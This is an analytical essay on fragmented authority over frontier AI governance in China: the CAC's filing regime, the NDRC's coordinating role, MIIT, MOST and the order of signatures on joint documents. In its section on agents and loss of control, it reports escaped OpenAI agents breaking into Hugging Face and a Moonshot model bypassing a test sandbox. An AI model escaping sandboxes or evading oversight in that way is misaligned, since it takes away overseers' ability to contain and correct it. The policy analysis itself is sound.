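# Institutional fragmentation in China's governance of frontier AI

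## How authority over policy is divided in China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose abilities may create risks to national security or public safety. In China, economic ministries, an internet regulator, Communist Party commissions, the intelligence service, the police and the military all have a claim on policy for such models. No public document puts any one of them in charge. The meaning of being in charge depends on how the Chinese system assigns authority in general, and parts of that system differ from the cabinets and regulators found elsewhere.

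### Party and state

The Communist Party and the government each have a hierarchy that runs from Beijing down to small towns. Roughly, the Party decides policy and the government administers it. *China Primer* (2026), from the US Congressional Research Service, describes the two hierarchies as interlocking, with the Party leader at each level outranking the government leader, so that a provincial Party secretary stands above the governor. The Party's seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, under General Secretary Xi Jinping, is the country's top decision-making body. The State Council is the government's cabinet, and its premier, Li Qiang, is also the Party's second-ranking official. The Party's third-ranking official heads the legislature, the National People's Congress. The armed forces are outside the State Council. They formally serve the Party rather than the country and answer to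 its Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

A ministry runs one field of administration under the State Council. A party commission is a standing committee of senior Party leaders that directs several ministries in one policy field. Its members have other jobs, so a commission office does the daily work, and the Party often houses that office in an existing ministry or agency. Despite its name, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which does economic planning, is a state body of ministerial rank and not a party commission.

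One organisation can have both a party name and a state name. The China analyst Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, gives two cases. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. In 2023 the Party revived a Central Science and Technology Commission and placed its office in the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), whose minister also directs the office. A company that submits papers to the CAC is dealing with a state regulator, but under its party name the same organisation works for a committee of Party leaders.

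According to Sheehan, every ministry that deals with AI reports to a party commission, yet almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC. The leaders above them set the direction and give approval but usually stay out of the details.

### Rank and joint issuance

Chinese organisations hold ranks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2013), bodies of equal rank cannot issue binding orders to each other, and often cannot make each other coordinate. Ministries, Party departments and provinces all have the same rank. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) therefore cannot order the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police, to share what it knows about an AI model, and MPS cannot give orders to MIIT. Either ministry can ask the other, but if that fails, the request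 has to go to someone who outranks both.

Requests to the military must go through more levels, because the Central Military Commission has the same rank as the entire State Council. A Foreign Ministry official who wants something from the military must take the request to the State Council, which may have to take it to the Politburo.

That description is thirteen years old, and reorganisations since then have changed many of the details, but the rule itself looks durable. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) had already traced the same pattern, in which many bodies must agree and none has authority over the rest, to the combination of ranks and divided functions. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (Asia Society, June 2026) still lists rank among the things the Foreign Ministry would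 need, but lacks, to direct the planners, the internet regulator, the police or the army.

The Congressional Research Service noted in 2013 that party bodies and security agencies have more influence over organisations of equal rank than other organisations do. An agency that also serves as a commission's office probably gains some of this influence, since it can approach other ministries on behalf of leaders who outrank them.

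Government bodies with overlapping remits publish policy jointly. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), when a matter falls within the authority of two or more State Council departments, they must either ask the State Council to issue a regulation or write a rule jointly. Each signatory then applies the rule within its own remit, and signing gives it no power over the others.

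The order in which ministries sign a policy is one measure of their influence, and budgets and careers depend on it, according to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The Cyberspace Administration of China signed the 2023 measures for generative AI first and the National Development and Reform Commission second, ahead of five other bodies. Such a list shows outsiders which bodies agreed to the text and roughly which had the most influence, but it is a poor guide to which would prevail if two of them later disagreed.

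### Laws, measures, opinions and standards

The Legislation Law sets out the formal way to resolve conflicts between documents issued by different bodies. Laws, which the National People's Congress and its standing committee pass, rank above administrative regulations, which the State Council issues. Both rank above departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue and often title "measures". Departmental rules all have the same authority. If two conflict, the State Council decides which applies, and it can change or annul either.

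Almost all of China's binding AI rules are departmental rules. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* describes layers of administrative rules and no comprehensive AI law. A departmental rule has to implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such grounds, it may not add to anyone's obligations or expand the issuing department's powers. The CAC, for example, could not make itself the authority on biological risks from AI just by issuing a measure, because a higher body would first have to provide the grounds.

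Companies cannot breach policy opinions and guidelines in the way that they can breach departmental measures. In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines containing 19 measures, which called for monitoring, risk-warning and emergency-response systems for AI, among other things. As VOA points out, the guidelines set a direction and leave government agencies to work out the standards, the enforcement and the duties of companies. Officials may nonetheless take them more seriously than a departmental measure, because the most authoritative documents in the Chinese system, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 account, are those that the Party's Central Committee has approved. A document's political weight can therefore differ from its legal force, and legal force alone is a poor guide to what ministries are likely to do next.

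Standards are technical texts on how to build, test or label something. They are not a separate category in the Legislation Law's ranking, but in practice they supply details that vague measures leave out. After the 2023 measures for generative AI, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which works under CAC guidance, drafted basic security requirements. The Carnegie Endowment judged that these were still burdensome but gave developers a clearer path to compliance. A developer who ignored them might not formally break any law but still struggle to satisfy the regulator.

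### Why frontier AI fits no single ministry

Governments divide their work by field, but a general-purpose AI model has uses in many fields. A model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can also help an attacker find them. The same model may help a biologist develop a vaccine or someone else develop a pathogen, speed up factory design, sort intelligence for an army, and answer a student's questions about Chinese politics in ways the Party dislikes. As the Asia Society puts it, "The technology is cross-domain, while the state remains organized by domain." Its concerns include cyber operations, biological design and military use, as well as two more speculative risks, recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and loss of human control.

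Each of these abilities gives a different body a reason to take part. Cyber attacks concern the police and the intelligence service, factories concern MIIT, and political answers concern the CAC. The less public bodies also speak out. In September 2026, the minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

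### Five functions and a test of ownership

The Asia Society breaks the governing of frontier AI into five functions, which it applies to the United States and China alike:

- technical evaluation, or finding out what a model can do;
- national-security review, or judging whether those abilities endanger the country;
- industrial policy, or weighing what a restriction would cost the economy;
- diplomatic coordination with other governments;
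- political authorisation, or getting a decision from leaders who can make it stick.

It finds that no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating frontier models and has authority across the fields involved, and that as a result "ownership remains blurred".

A body would own frontier AI if it held all five functions or could command the bodies that hold them. An agency with no testers on its staff could therefore qualify if it could order tests and act on the results, but a coordinator that can only call meetings would not.

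The test is informative only for bodies below the Politburo Standing Committee, which can command everyone and so would pass on any issue. The test is also demanding. It includes diplomacy partly because the Asia Society was writing about forthcoming talks between Washington and Beijing, but a domestic regulator can arguably own a risk without negotiating over it. The same analysis finds no US agency that combines all five functions, so failing the test is not in itself a sign of disorder peculiar to China.

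The expertise-authority gap is a narrower problem, in which the bodies able to test models are not the ones with power over them. Chinese technical institutes, for instance, may be able to assess a model but have no authority to define what counts as a national-security priority. A government could close this gap and still have no single body in charge of frontier AI policy. If Beijing gave a testing institute the power to block a model's release, other ministries would still handle trade-offs with industry and talks with foreign governments.

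### The main bodies

Sheehan and the Asia Society largely agree on who does what.

| Body | What it is | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Party commission | Directs internet and data policy, with the CAC as its office |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Party commission | Steers science and technology strategy, with its office in MOST |
| CAC | State regulator and party office | Lead author and enforcer of the binding AI rules |
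| NDRC | State planning agency | Plans the economy and reportedly coordinates AI policy across ministries |
| MIIT | Ministry | Handles industrial uses of AI and many technical standards |
| MOST | Ministry and party office | Funds research and advises leaders on long-term direction |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Ministry | Runs export controls and takes part in trade talks |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Ministry | Represents China in international talks on AI |
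| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Intelligence and counter-intelligence service | Takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities |
| MPS | Police ministry | Enforces network security and pursues cybercrime |
| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | The Party's armed forces | Follows military uses and risks of AI |
| TC260 | Standards committee | Writes AI safety standards under CAC guidance |
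| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of existing institutions | Describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |

### How much outsiders know

Some of the entries above come from published texts and others from conversations, most clearly the NDRC's. Sheehan writes that the top leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT arrived, without announcing it. He has heard but cannot confirm that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group across the government. The public evidence is that the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023, which is consistent with this account but does not prove it. He also warns that turf wars are very hard to understand from outside and that parts of his map are informed speculation.

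Even in the 1980s, when foreign scholars had unusually good access to Chinese officials, most of what they learned concerned the economic agencies, according to Lieberthal and Lampton's volume. No scholar had systematic access to serving ministers or anyone above them, and officials considered direct questions about the security services or the core of the Party improper. Some of those bodies may be among the most influential on frontier AI. The text of a measure and the list of its signatories are fairly solid evidence. Stories about which officials influence Xi are much weaker, but there is often little other evidence about the intelligence service and the army.

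## How the internet regulator came to control the release of AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to file it with the CAC. The CAC acquired this power without a law making it the AI regulator. It originally managed what people could read and post online, and it extended that role to each new kind of software that produced or spread content.

### From online content to algorithms

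When the State Council published a national plan for AI in 2017, the Ministry of Science and Technology led the work and the CAC had only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Officials then thought of AI mainly as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. The CAC became involved because of recommendation algorithms, which choose the news, videos and goods each user sees. By the early 2020s, hundreds of millions of people used these algorithms every day on platforms such as Douyin and Weibo. A personalised feed could push aside the top stories that officials had approved.

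The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Platforms had to let users turn off personalisation and had to "actively transmit positive energy". Some of the rules protected consumers and had little to do with politics. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) mentions a ban on using people's preferences and buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

The Carnegie Endowment considers many of these provisions too vague to enforce, but the rules also set up a registry, which turned out to matter more. Providers had to file details with the CAC and carry out a security assessment if their algorithms had "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization," which roughly means they could sway or rally large numbers of people. By running the registry, officials learned what information was worth asking for and which interventions were technically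 feasible.

In January 2023 the CAC added rules on synthetic media, including deepfakes. The rules required services to check users' real names and label synthetic content, and extended the filing duty to companies that supplied the underlying technology. In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues treat the registry as central to the CAC's approach to AI. They cite a count of 2,579 entries by August 2024, of which only 188 were generative AI services. Most of the rest concerned synthetic media.

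### The generative AI measures of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the CAC at first drafted a stricter version of its earlier rules. Its April 2023 draft required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no language model developer could guarantee. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and Baidu, which had a chatbot in limited release, quietly lobbied for similar ones.

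The Chinese central government published the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in July, and it took effect on 15 August. Article 7 requires providers to take effective measures to increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, so companies can comply without perfect data. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese companies had delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules, and released several major products once the rules were in force.

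Most of the measures concern content, data and users. Providers are responsible for what their models generate, as any other producer of online content would be. They must train on lawfully obtained data, protect what users type in, keep minors from becoming addicted, and stop and report illegal content. Article 4 begins its list of duties with the Core Socialist Values and a ban on content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image, and covers discrimination, intellectual property and privacy later in the list.

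The CAC has kept adding rules as new products appeared, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata, and platforms have had to check for the hidden ones. Rules on AI companions, which simulate a human personality, took effect in July 2026 and require safeguards against emotional dependence.

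In 2023 the CAC lost some of its power over data to a new National Data Administration, because the leadership wanted data to contribute more to the economy and the CAC had concentrated on regulating it. The new body's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise.

### Filing a chatbot

Suppose that a Beijing company has trained its own language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. The company must first determine whether it has to file. The measures clearly cover the chatbot, because they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API) that other companies connect to.

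If the company had only connected its app to another developer's filed model, it would have needed just a lighter procedure called registration, which the CAC's local offices handle. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a lawyers' guide, explains when each procedure applies. A company that puts an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it to the public needs a full filing. Writing prompts for a filed model, or connecting it to a library of documents, normally doesn't change the model's status. Substantial retraining may create a new model that needs its own filing, but no public rule specifies how much retraining that takes.

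Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. A public general-purpose chatbot probably meets that description. The article requires the provider to carry out the assessment, so at least formally, the company examines its own product. Outside organisations can also take part, since Article 19 binds the bodies and staff involved in assessments to secrecy.

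The company then prepares a filing. According to Mondaq, this usually has to explain the model's origin, its training data and what the service can do, along with the company's safety precautions and its controls on content and risk. The measures contain no test questions or pass marks, so developers look to standards for these details, above all TC260's basic security requirements. These translate broad duties, such as preventing subversive or discriminatory output, into criteria a company can check.

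Beijing's local office gives applicants one-to-one guidance. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that the city had completed 216 filings by February 2026, more than anywhere else in the country. After filing, a company must display the model's name and filing number in its product. It still has to moderate content and handle complaints, and a major change to the model or the service may require a new procedure.

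Foreign companies go through the same process. The CAC listed Apple Intelligence, the AI functions on Apple's phones, as filed on 8 July 2026. IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) found that Apple's newer phones now carry three filing numbers in China, one for Apple's own model and two for models from Alibaba. Apple's number includes the digits 20250616. Judging only from the format, these may be the date the process began, which would mean Apple waited more than a year.

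### What the regulator can refuse

None of the 24 articles in the measures expressly allows the CAC to refuse a filing. Article 23 separately covers services that need a permit under other laws, which suggests that the drafters did not think of filing as a permit. Article 17 also sets no deadline for filing, although Legal 500 and Wang and colleagues both say companies must file before launch.

In practice, the filing requirement probably differs little from a licence. A company without a filing number risks punishment if it opens its chatbot to the public, so an office that kept asking for more documents could delay a launch indefinitely without formally refusing it. Where other laws provide no penalty, Article 21 lets the authorities issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical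 measures, which in practice would mean blocking it.

Enforcement has become more active. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI applications, and missing filings and registrations were among its first targets. According to Mondaq, the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The guide also describes a company that connected its product to a filed model and assumed it had nothing more to do, until local inspectors required it to correct the omission.

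ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives the latest count, published in November, of 1,245 services filed and 955 applications registered by the end of October. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and Mondaq gives those for April.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
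|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. These are counts of services, in which a small company's writing assistant and a frontier developer's main chatbot each count as one. They do not measure how many models or developers China has, or how capable the models are.

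### Models and uses outside the CAC's reach

The filing duty depends on who receives a service, so it leaves out several activities that matter for frontier AI. Article 2 of the Chinese central government's measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

This exemption covers internal use, so a developer could train a highly capable model and have it write code or run experiments on the company's own network for months without filing anything. According to Mondaq, ordinary businesses can likewise let their staff use a closed internal tool without a filing, as long as they follow the general laws on data and personal information. As written, the text would also exempt a Chinese developer that offered a model only to customers abroad.

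Research also falls outside the measures. Some of it may come under the ethics reviews that the industry ministry oversees, which can require outside experts to examine highly autonomous AI meant for safety-critical uses. But the CAC would not learn of a dangerous experiment through its own filing process.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. Their developers publish the numerical parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. The measures do not address the publication of weights. Anyone who hosts such a model for the Chinese public must file, but publishing a file for download is not obviously the same as providing a service that generates content, and someone who runs the model privately provides no service. Many leading Chinese developers release their weights, but most of them also run public chatbots that require filing, so the CAC can put pressure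 on them through their chatbots even if it has no clear power over the weights.

The Ministry of Commerce has also begun to deal with open-weight release. In October 2026, shortly after the government proposed export controls on AI technology, the developer MiniMax registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models with the ministry, as Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

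The measures have no article on models that could copy themselves to other computers, or help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen. Article 4 mentions national security, but in a list of prohibited content. A lawyer could argue that this covers instructions for making a weapon. It would be much harder to argue that it covers a model that finds software flaws, because the output is ordinary technical text with many legitimate uses.

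Other articles are broader. Article 1 lists protecting national security among the aims, and Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. The CAC could therefore ask a company about dangerous capabilities. It would have a weaker legal basis for blocking a model that has them, because a new obligation needs support in a higher law. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law may eventually provide that support. Its new Article 20 calls for stronger risk prevention and security supervision of AI. The article creates no detailed duties, but Legal 500 regards it as a basis for later rules.

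### Agents and loss of control

The CAC's concerns now extend beyond its 2023 measures. Sheehan writes that for most of its time as an AI regulator, it concentrated on political risks, which it calls "content security". Over roughly the past two years, it and the organisations under it have also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyber attacks and the risks of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A framework issued under its guidance in 2024 had already raised the possibility that a future AI could obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power.

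In May 2026 the CAC and two other bodies issued a policy on agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers should be able to detect an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from the damage, and users should keep the final decision. China has also started drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

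Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, went further on 1 September 2026, calling for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, circumvent safety boundaries and attack real production systems. A sandbox is a closed computing environment for running software that might misbehave. That July, escaped OpenAI agents had broken into the model repository Hugging Face, and researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August.

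These remarks are good evidence of the CAC's concerns but much weaker evidence of its powers, since they imposed no duty on anyone. Escapes of this kind can also happen while a developer or an institute is still testing a model, when there may be no public service to file. To act on Wang's concern, the CAC would have to supervise developers earlier than its current measures allow.

### How party ties help and limit the CAC

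The CAC is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, so it can bring problems to senior leaders without going through another ministry. Xi Jinping used to chair the commission, but according to Sheehan, the chair is now Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and closest aide. It is hard to tell from outside whether the change has strengthened or weakened the CAC. No other chair can match Xi's authority, but Xi has many other demands on his time and Cai sees him constantly, so the CAC's requests may reach him as easily as before.

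The same party role ties the CAC to propaganda work. Niu Yibing, a deputy head of the office, presented its new rules on AI companions in 2026 at a press briefing linked to a national conference on "online civility". 黃 reported in *《駐京專電》網信辦：就《數字虛擬人信息服務管理辦法》公開徵求意見* that Niu praised AI for supporting quality content and helping to cultivate good manners, then listed false information, threats to personal data, and ethics as problems. In the reported remarks, he did not mention cyber weapons or runaway models.

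Sheehan describes the CAC as centred on the Party, focused on ideology and largely domestic. Its staff and local offices therefore have experience judging whether a sentence is politically acceptable, but that experience is much less helpful for judging whether a model can hack into a bank. Other ministries might also be reluctant to accept a content regulator's view on biology or military technology, though there is little public evidence either way.

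Of the five functions that would make up ownership of frontier AI, the CAC has part of technical evaluation and part of security review, along with a good route to political authorisation. It does not run industrial policy or diplomacy and cannot command the bodies that do. If they resist, it has to go through Cai or someone above him.

### Whether China already has a release gate

Some observers think China has already solved the problem of stopping a dangerous model before launch. The trade publication Compliance Week makes this claim in the title of *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026). Mythos is a model from the US developer Anthropic, and China's state security minister has said it could pose a serious risk to critical infrastructure. China's "Mythos moment" would presumably come when a Chinese developer had a similar model.

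Public chatbots in China must go through an official procedure before launch, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has handled more than a thousand cases. It can find and punish companies that skip the procedure. In 2023 the whole industry held its products back for months, and it would probably do so again if the CAC asked. The CAC has also already adapted a registry built for recommendation algorithms to cover language models.

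One explanation is that officials introduced controls on the release of AI services to control political content. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, argues that political requirements are increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and operated. The group campaigns against censorship, but the enforcement record is consistent with its argument. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of developments in 2025, finds that penalties across the country mainly concerned failures of content control and missing filings. It also describes an emergency guide from TC260 that lists serious violations of the Core Socialist Values and large data leaks among its examples of larger incidents. Five such incidents within 24 hours require an immediate report to the authorities.

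I find the reply convincing about what the CAC tests for today, but less convincing about what it could test for later.

 

A model could satisfy every requirement on political content and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. TC260 could fairly easily write a test for that ability into a standard, and the CAC could expect companies to include it in their assessments, but the CAC would still need people able to run the test and interpret the results.

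To control AI at an earlier stage, by covering internal use, research or the publication of weights, the CAC would have to change the scope of the 2023 measures. It would probably need the agreement of the six other bodies that signed them and firmer support in a higher-ranking law. Some of those bodies want Chinese AI to spread quickly through the economy and would have reasons to object. For now, the CAC can keep a dangerous chatbot from the Chinese public if someone recognises the danger in time, but it has no comparable procedure for models that developers use only internally or release for download.

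## The planning, science and industry ministries and the party bodies above them

The NDRC, MIIT and MOST all have reasons to want Chinese AI to develop and spread quickly. MOST led AI policy before the CAC did, the NDRC has reportedly coordinated it since soon after ChatGPT appeared, and MIIT's institutes do much of the technical work behind the rules. None of the three can give orders to the others or to the CAC, so a serious disagreement has to go up to a small group of Party leaders.

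### How the science ministry lost the lead

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) ran the 2017 national AI plan much like any other research programme. It set up advisory committees and funded basic research and applications, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Its expert committees published principles on AI ethics and governance. Companies had no legal duty to follow them, but Sheehan finds that some of the principles still influence the wording of major documents, including China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

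The CAC overtook MOST during the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020. The 2023 reorganisation then changed MOST's job. The Party placed the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission in the ministry, which shed some peripheral work, such as agricultural science, and concentrated on long-term planning, technologies for which China still depends on other countries, and reform of the research system. People in China have told Sheehan that MOST is now supposed to be China's version of the US Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. He is unsure how close the parallel is, because MOST is more directly involved in research funding.

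MOST probably has better access to the top leadership than it used to, through Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member who chairs the commission. It has less influence over rules. If a Chinese laboratory trained a model with alarming abilities, MOST could explain the danger to Ding and might pressure the laboratory through its grants, but another ministry would have to write the restriction.

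### The NDRC's unpublished role

The NDRC, which Sheehan describes as a "super ministry", has money, talented staff and a say in most large public investments. Before 2023 its work on AI mostly concerned hardware. It ran a project to put data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve the crowded east.

ChatGPT arrived when the Chinese economy was weak. Growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and new US export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the NDRC gained influence because the Party concluded that it could not pursue policies designed purely for control. That fits Sheehan's account of the unannounced coordinating role, but neither account gives much detail about what that role involves.

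The Carnegie Endowment describes one instrument, called "macro-policy orientation consistency evaluations". Before a new regulation takes effect, officials assess how it might affect the economy, especially business confidence. If the CAC wanted six weeks of testing before every update to a large model, for example, officials would have to estimate what the delay would cost Chinese developers, and the CAC might end up with two weeks, or with testing for major updates only. The procedure can therefore soften a safety rule, but only after a ministry has drafted one.

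According to the Asia Society, the NDRC appears to form small task forces with people from other ministries and local planning commissions. It also reportedly houses the office of a leading group on the semiconductor industry, which includes a unit for AI. Huang Ru, an NDRC vice-chair and microelectronics specialist, reportedly helps run this work. So the NDRC has some technical knowledge, but mainly of chips and computing power. The Asia Society says it is not primarily a technical agency and that its AI work concerns data centres and industry, not the safety of frontier models. CnAISDA, the AI safety association, reportedly comes under the NDRC, but that does not give the NDRC testers of its own.

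The NDRC's strongest leverage may be over who owns AI companies. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that in late April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. The Asia Society may have been referring to Manus when it wrote that the NDRC was gaining influence in cases where AI firms restructure overseas. This would be a real power over developers, but it applies when a company changes hands, which may be unrelated to what its models can do.

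### What the AI Plus plan put in writing

The NDRC's one published mandate on AI concerns AI Plus, a national campaign to spread AI through the economy and public services. Before the government issued a detailed plan, the Carnegie Endowment called the campaign "a policy meme" because it signalled ambition without assigning specific tasks to particular ministries.

The State Council's plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It sets a target for more than 70 per cent of the relevant market to be using smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. One sentence near the end instructs the NDRC to "strengthen overall coordination". Because the State Council outranks every ministry, the NDRC can cite that sentence whenever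 another ministry questions its involvement.

The scope of the NDRC's mandate is much less clear. The same plan calls for better AI laws, changes to security assessment and filing, and systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. The mandate could mean that the NDRC coordinates all of this work, or only that it promotes the use of AI while each safety task stays with the ministry that already had it.

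NDRC officials have mostly talked as if the narrow reading were right. Zhang Kailin, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation and high-tech department, promised coordination to keep localities and companies from "disorderly competition" and from all copying each other, as Yicai Global's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap* reported. At a news conference in November 2026, NDRC officials presented AI Plus under the new five-year plan as a source of economic growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

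The NDRC has shown some signs of a wider interest. In May 2026 its head, Zheng Shanjie, visited the Shanghai AI Laboratory and called for stronger overall planning and more capacity in AI safety, according to a press release carried by United Daily News. In July the NDRC published an action plan for international cooperation on AI. Most of its eight headings concern subjects such as data, computing power, open-source software and training, but one covers sharing information about cyber threats, cooperating on emergency response and preventing misuse. The plan places no duties on Chinese developers and names no body to check them. I think the plan is evidence that the NDRC wants a voice on safety, but very little evidence that it has any authority over it.

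Some local governments have dealt with the same problem by creating a single office. In December 2025 the Haizhu district of Guangzhou opened an AI development bureau, and one of its officials said it would help with "fragmented management, scattered resources and a lack of strategic coordination". But Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments* describes the bureau's work as planning, attracting companies and finding uses for their products, and a single office for developing the AI industry is much easier to create than one for managing AI risk.

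### MIIT and the ethics reviews

MIIT is responsible for industrial uses of AI, which include almost anything a business might do with it. Sheehan writes that MIIT also co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work to support them, often through subordinate organisations such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). These organisations write industry standards and carry out some testing and certification, so a CAC rule may depend heavily on engineers who work for MIIT.

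MIIT has also taken over from MOST, the science ministry, on ethics reviews. MOST led the early push to make these reviews mandatory in sensitive fields of research, including AI, but MIIT took the lead when officials wrote them into a final regulation in 2025.

The transfer matters for frontier AI because the reviews can cover research that developers never have to file with the CAC, and they are one of the few existing procedures that could catch a dangerous model early. MIIT, which is now responsible for them, has staff who know the companies and the technology better than most regulators do. But its main job is getting AI into factories, which gives it an obvious reason not to let the reviews become slow or strict.

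### Who controls data

The National Data Administration, which took over some of the CAC's data powers in 2023, comes under the NDRC. According to the Asia Society, its job is to build a national data market and reduce large technology companies' control over the data they have collected. Progress has been difficult because companies have strong incentives to keep valuable data to themselves, and they reportedly resisted early efforts to inventory it.

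In October 2026 the government established China National Data Group, a state-owned enterprise. The group will run commercial data services while the administration continues to write policy, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as the group's investor on behalf of the State Council.

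If a developer wanted hospital records to train a medical model, the National Data Administration would now favor circulating them, while the CAC would want to know whether the developer had obtained them lawfully and protected the patients' personal information. The 2023 reform kept these two jobs separate, giving the promotion of data sharing to the newly created National Data Administration and leaving data protection with the CAC.

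### What the order of signatures can show

Joint documents give the best public evidence of how these bodies rank in practice. MIIT led on standards, in its *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), and on AI in manufacturing, in its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) led on the use of AI by officials, in its *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). It also led on the 2023 measures for generative AI and the May 2026 opinions on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists the three issuers of the agent opinions in order.

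| Document | Date | Signatories, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Measures for generative AI services | July 2023 | CAC, NDRC, five other bodies including MIIT |
| Guidelines on standards for the AI industry | June 2024 | MIIT, CAC, NDRC, Standardization Administration |
| Guidelines on large models in government | October 2025 | CAC, NDRC |
| Opinions on AI in manufacturing | December 2025, published January 2026 | MIIT, CAC, NDRC, Ministry of Education, MOFCOM, SASAC, State Administration for Market Regulation, National Data Administration |
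| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT |

Which agency signs first seems to depend on the document's subject. MIIT signs first when the subject is industry, and the CAC when it is a service or the government's own use of AI. The NDRC is the reported coordinator but signs none of the five documents first. It signs second on the CAC's three documents and third on MIIT's two, after MIIT and the CAC.

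I would put more weight on whether a ministry signs a document than on where its name appears. Chinese government documents usually list departments in a standing order, with the NDRC near the top, and the later names on the manufacturing opinions appear to follow it. The NDRC's high position could partly reflect protocol. MOST's absence is harder to attribute to protocol. It signed none of the four documents from 2024 onwards, which supports Sheehan's view that it has been less involved in domestic regulation since the reorganisation.

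The signatures also do not show who changed the text. The 2023 measures were much softer than the CAC's draft, and the NDRC signed the final version, but scholars and companies had also asked for many of the changes. The NDRC may have forced the CAC to accept them, or simply agreed with a decision the CAC had already made.

### The opinions on AI agents

The May 2026 opinions are the most useful example of this coordination because they cover AI systems that act, not only what chatbots write. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes a full translation. Of the opinions' 38 numbered points, 19 describe places where China wants to use agents, from power grids and hospitals to courts. Ten concern security, governance and self-regulation, and the rest cover technology, standards and building up the industry.

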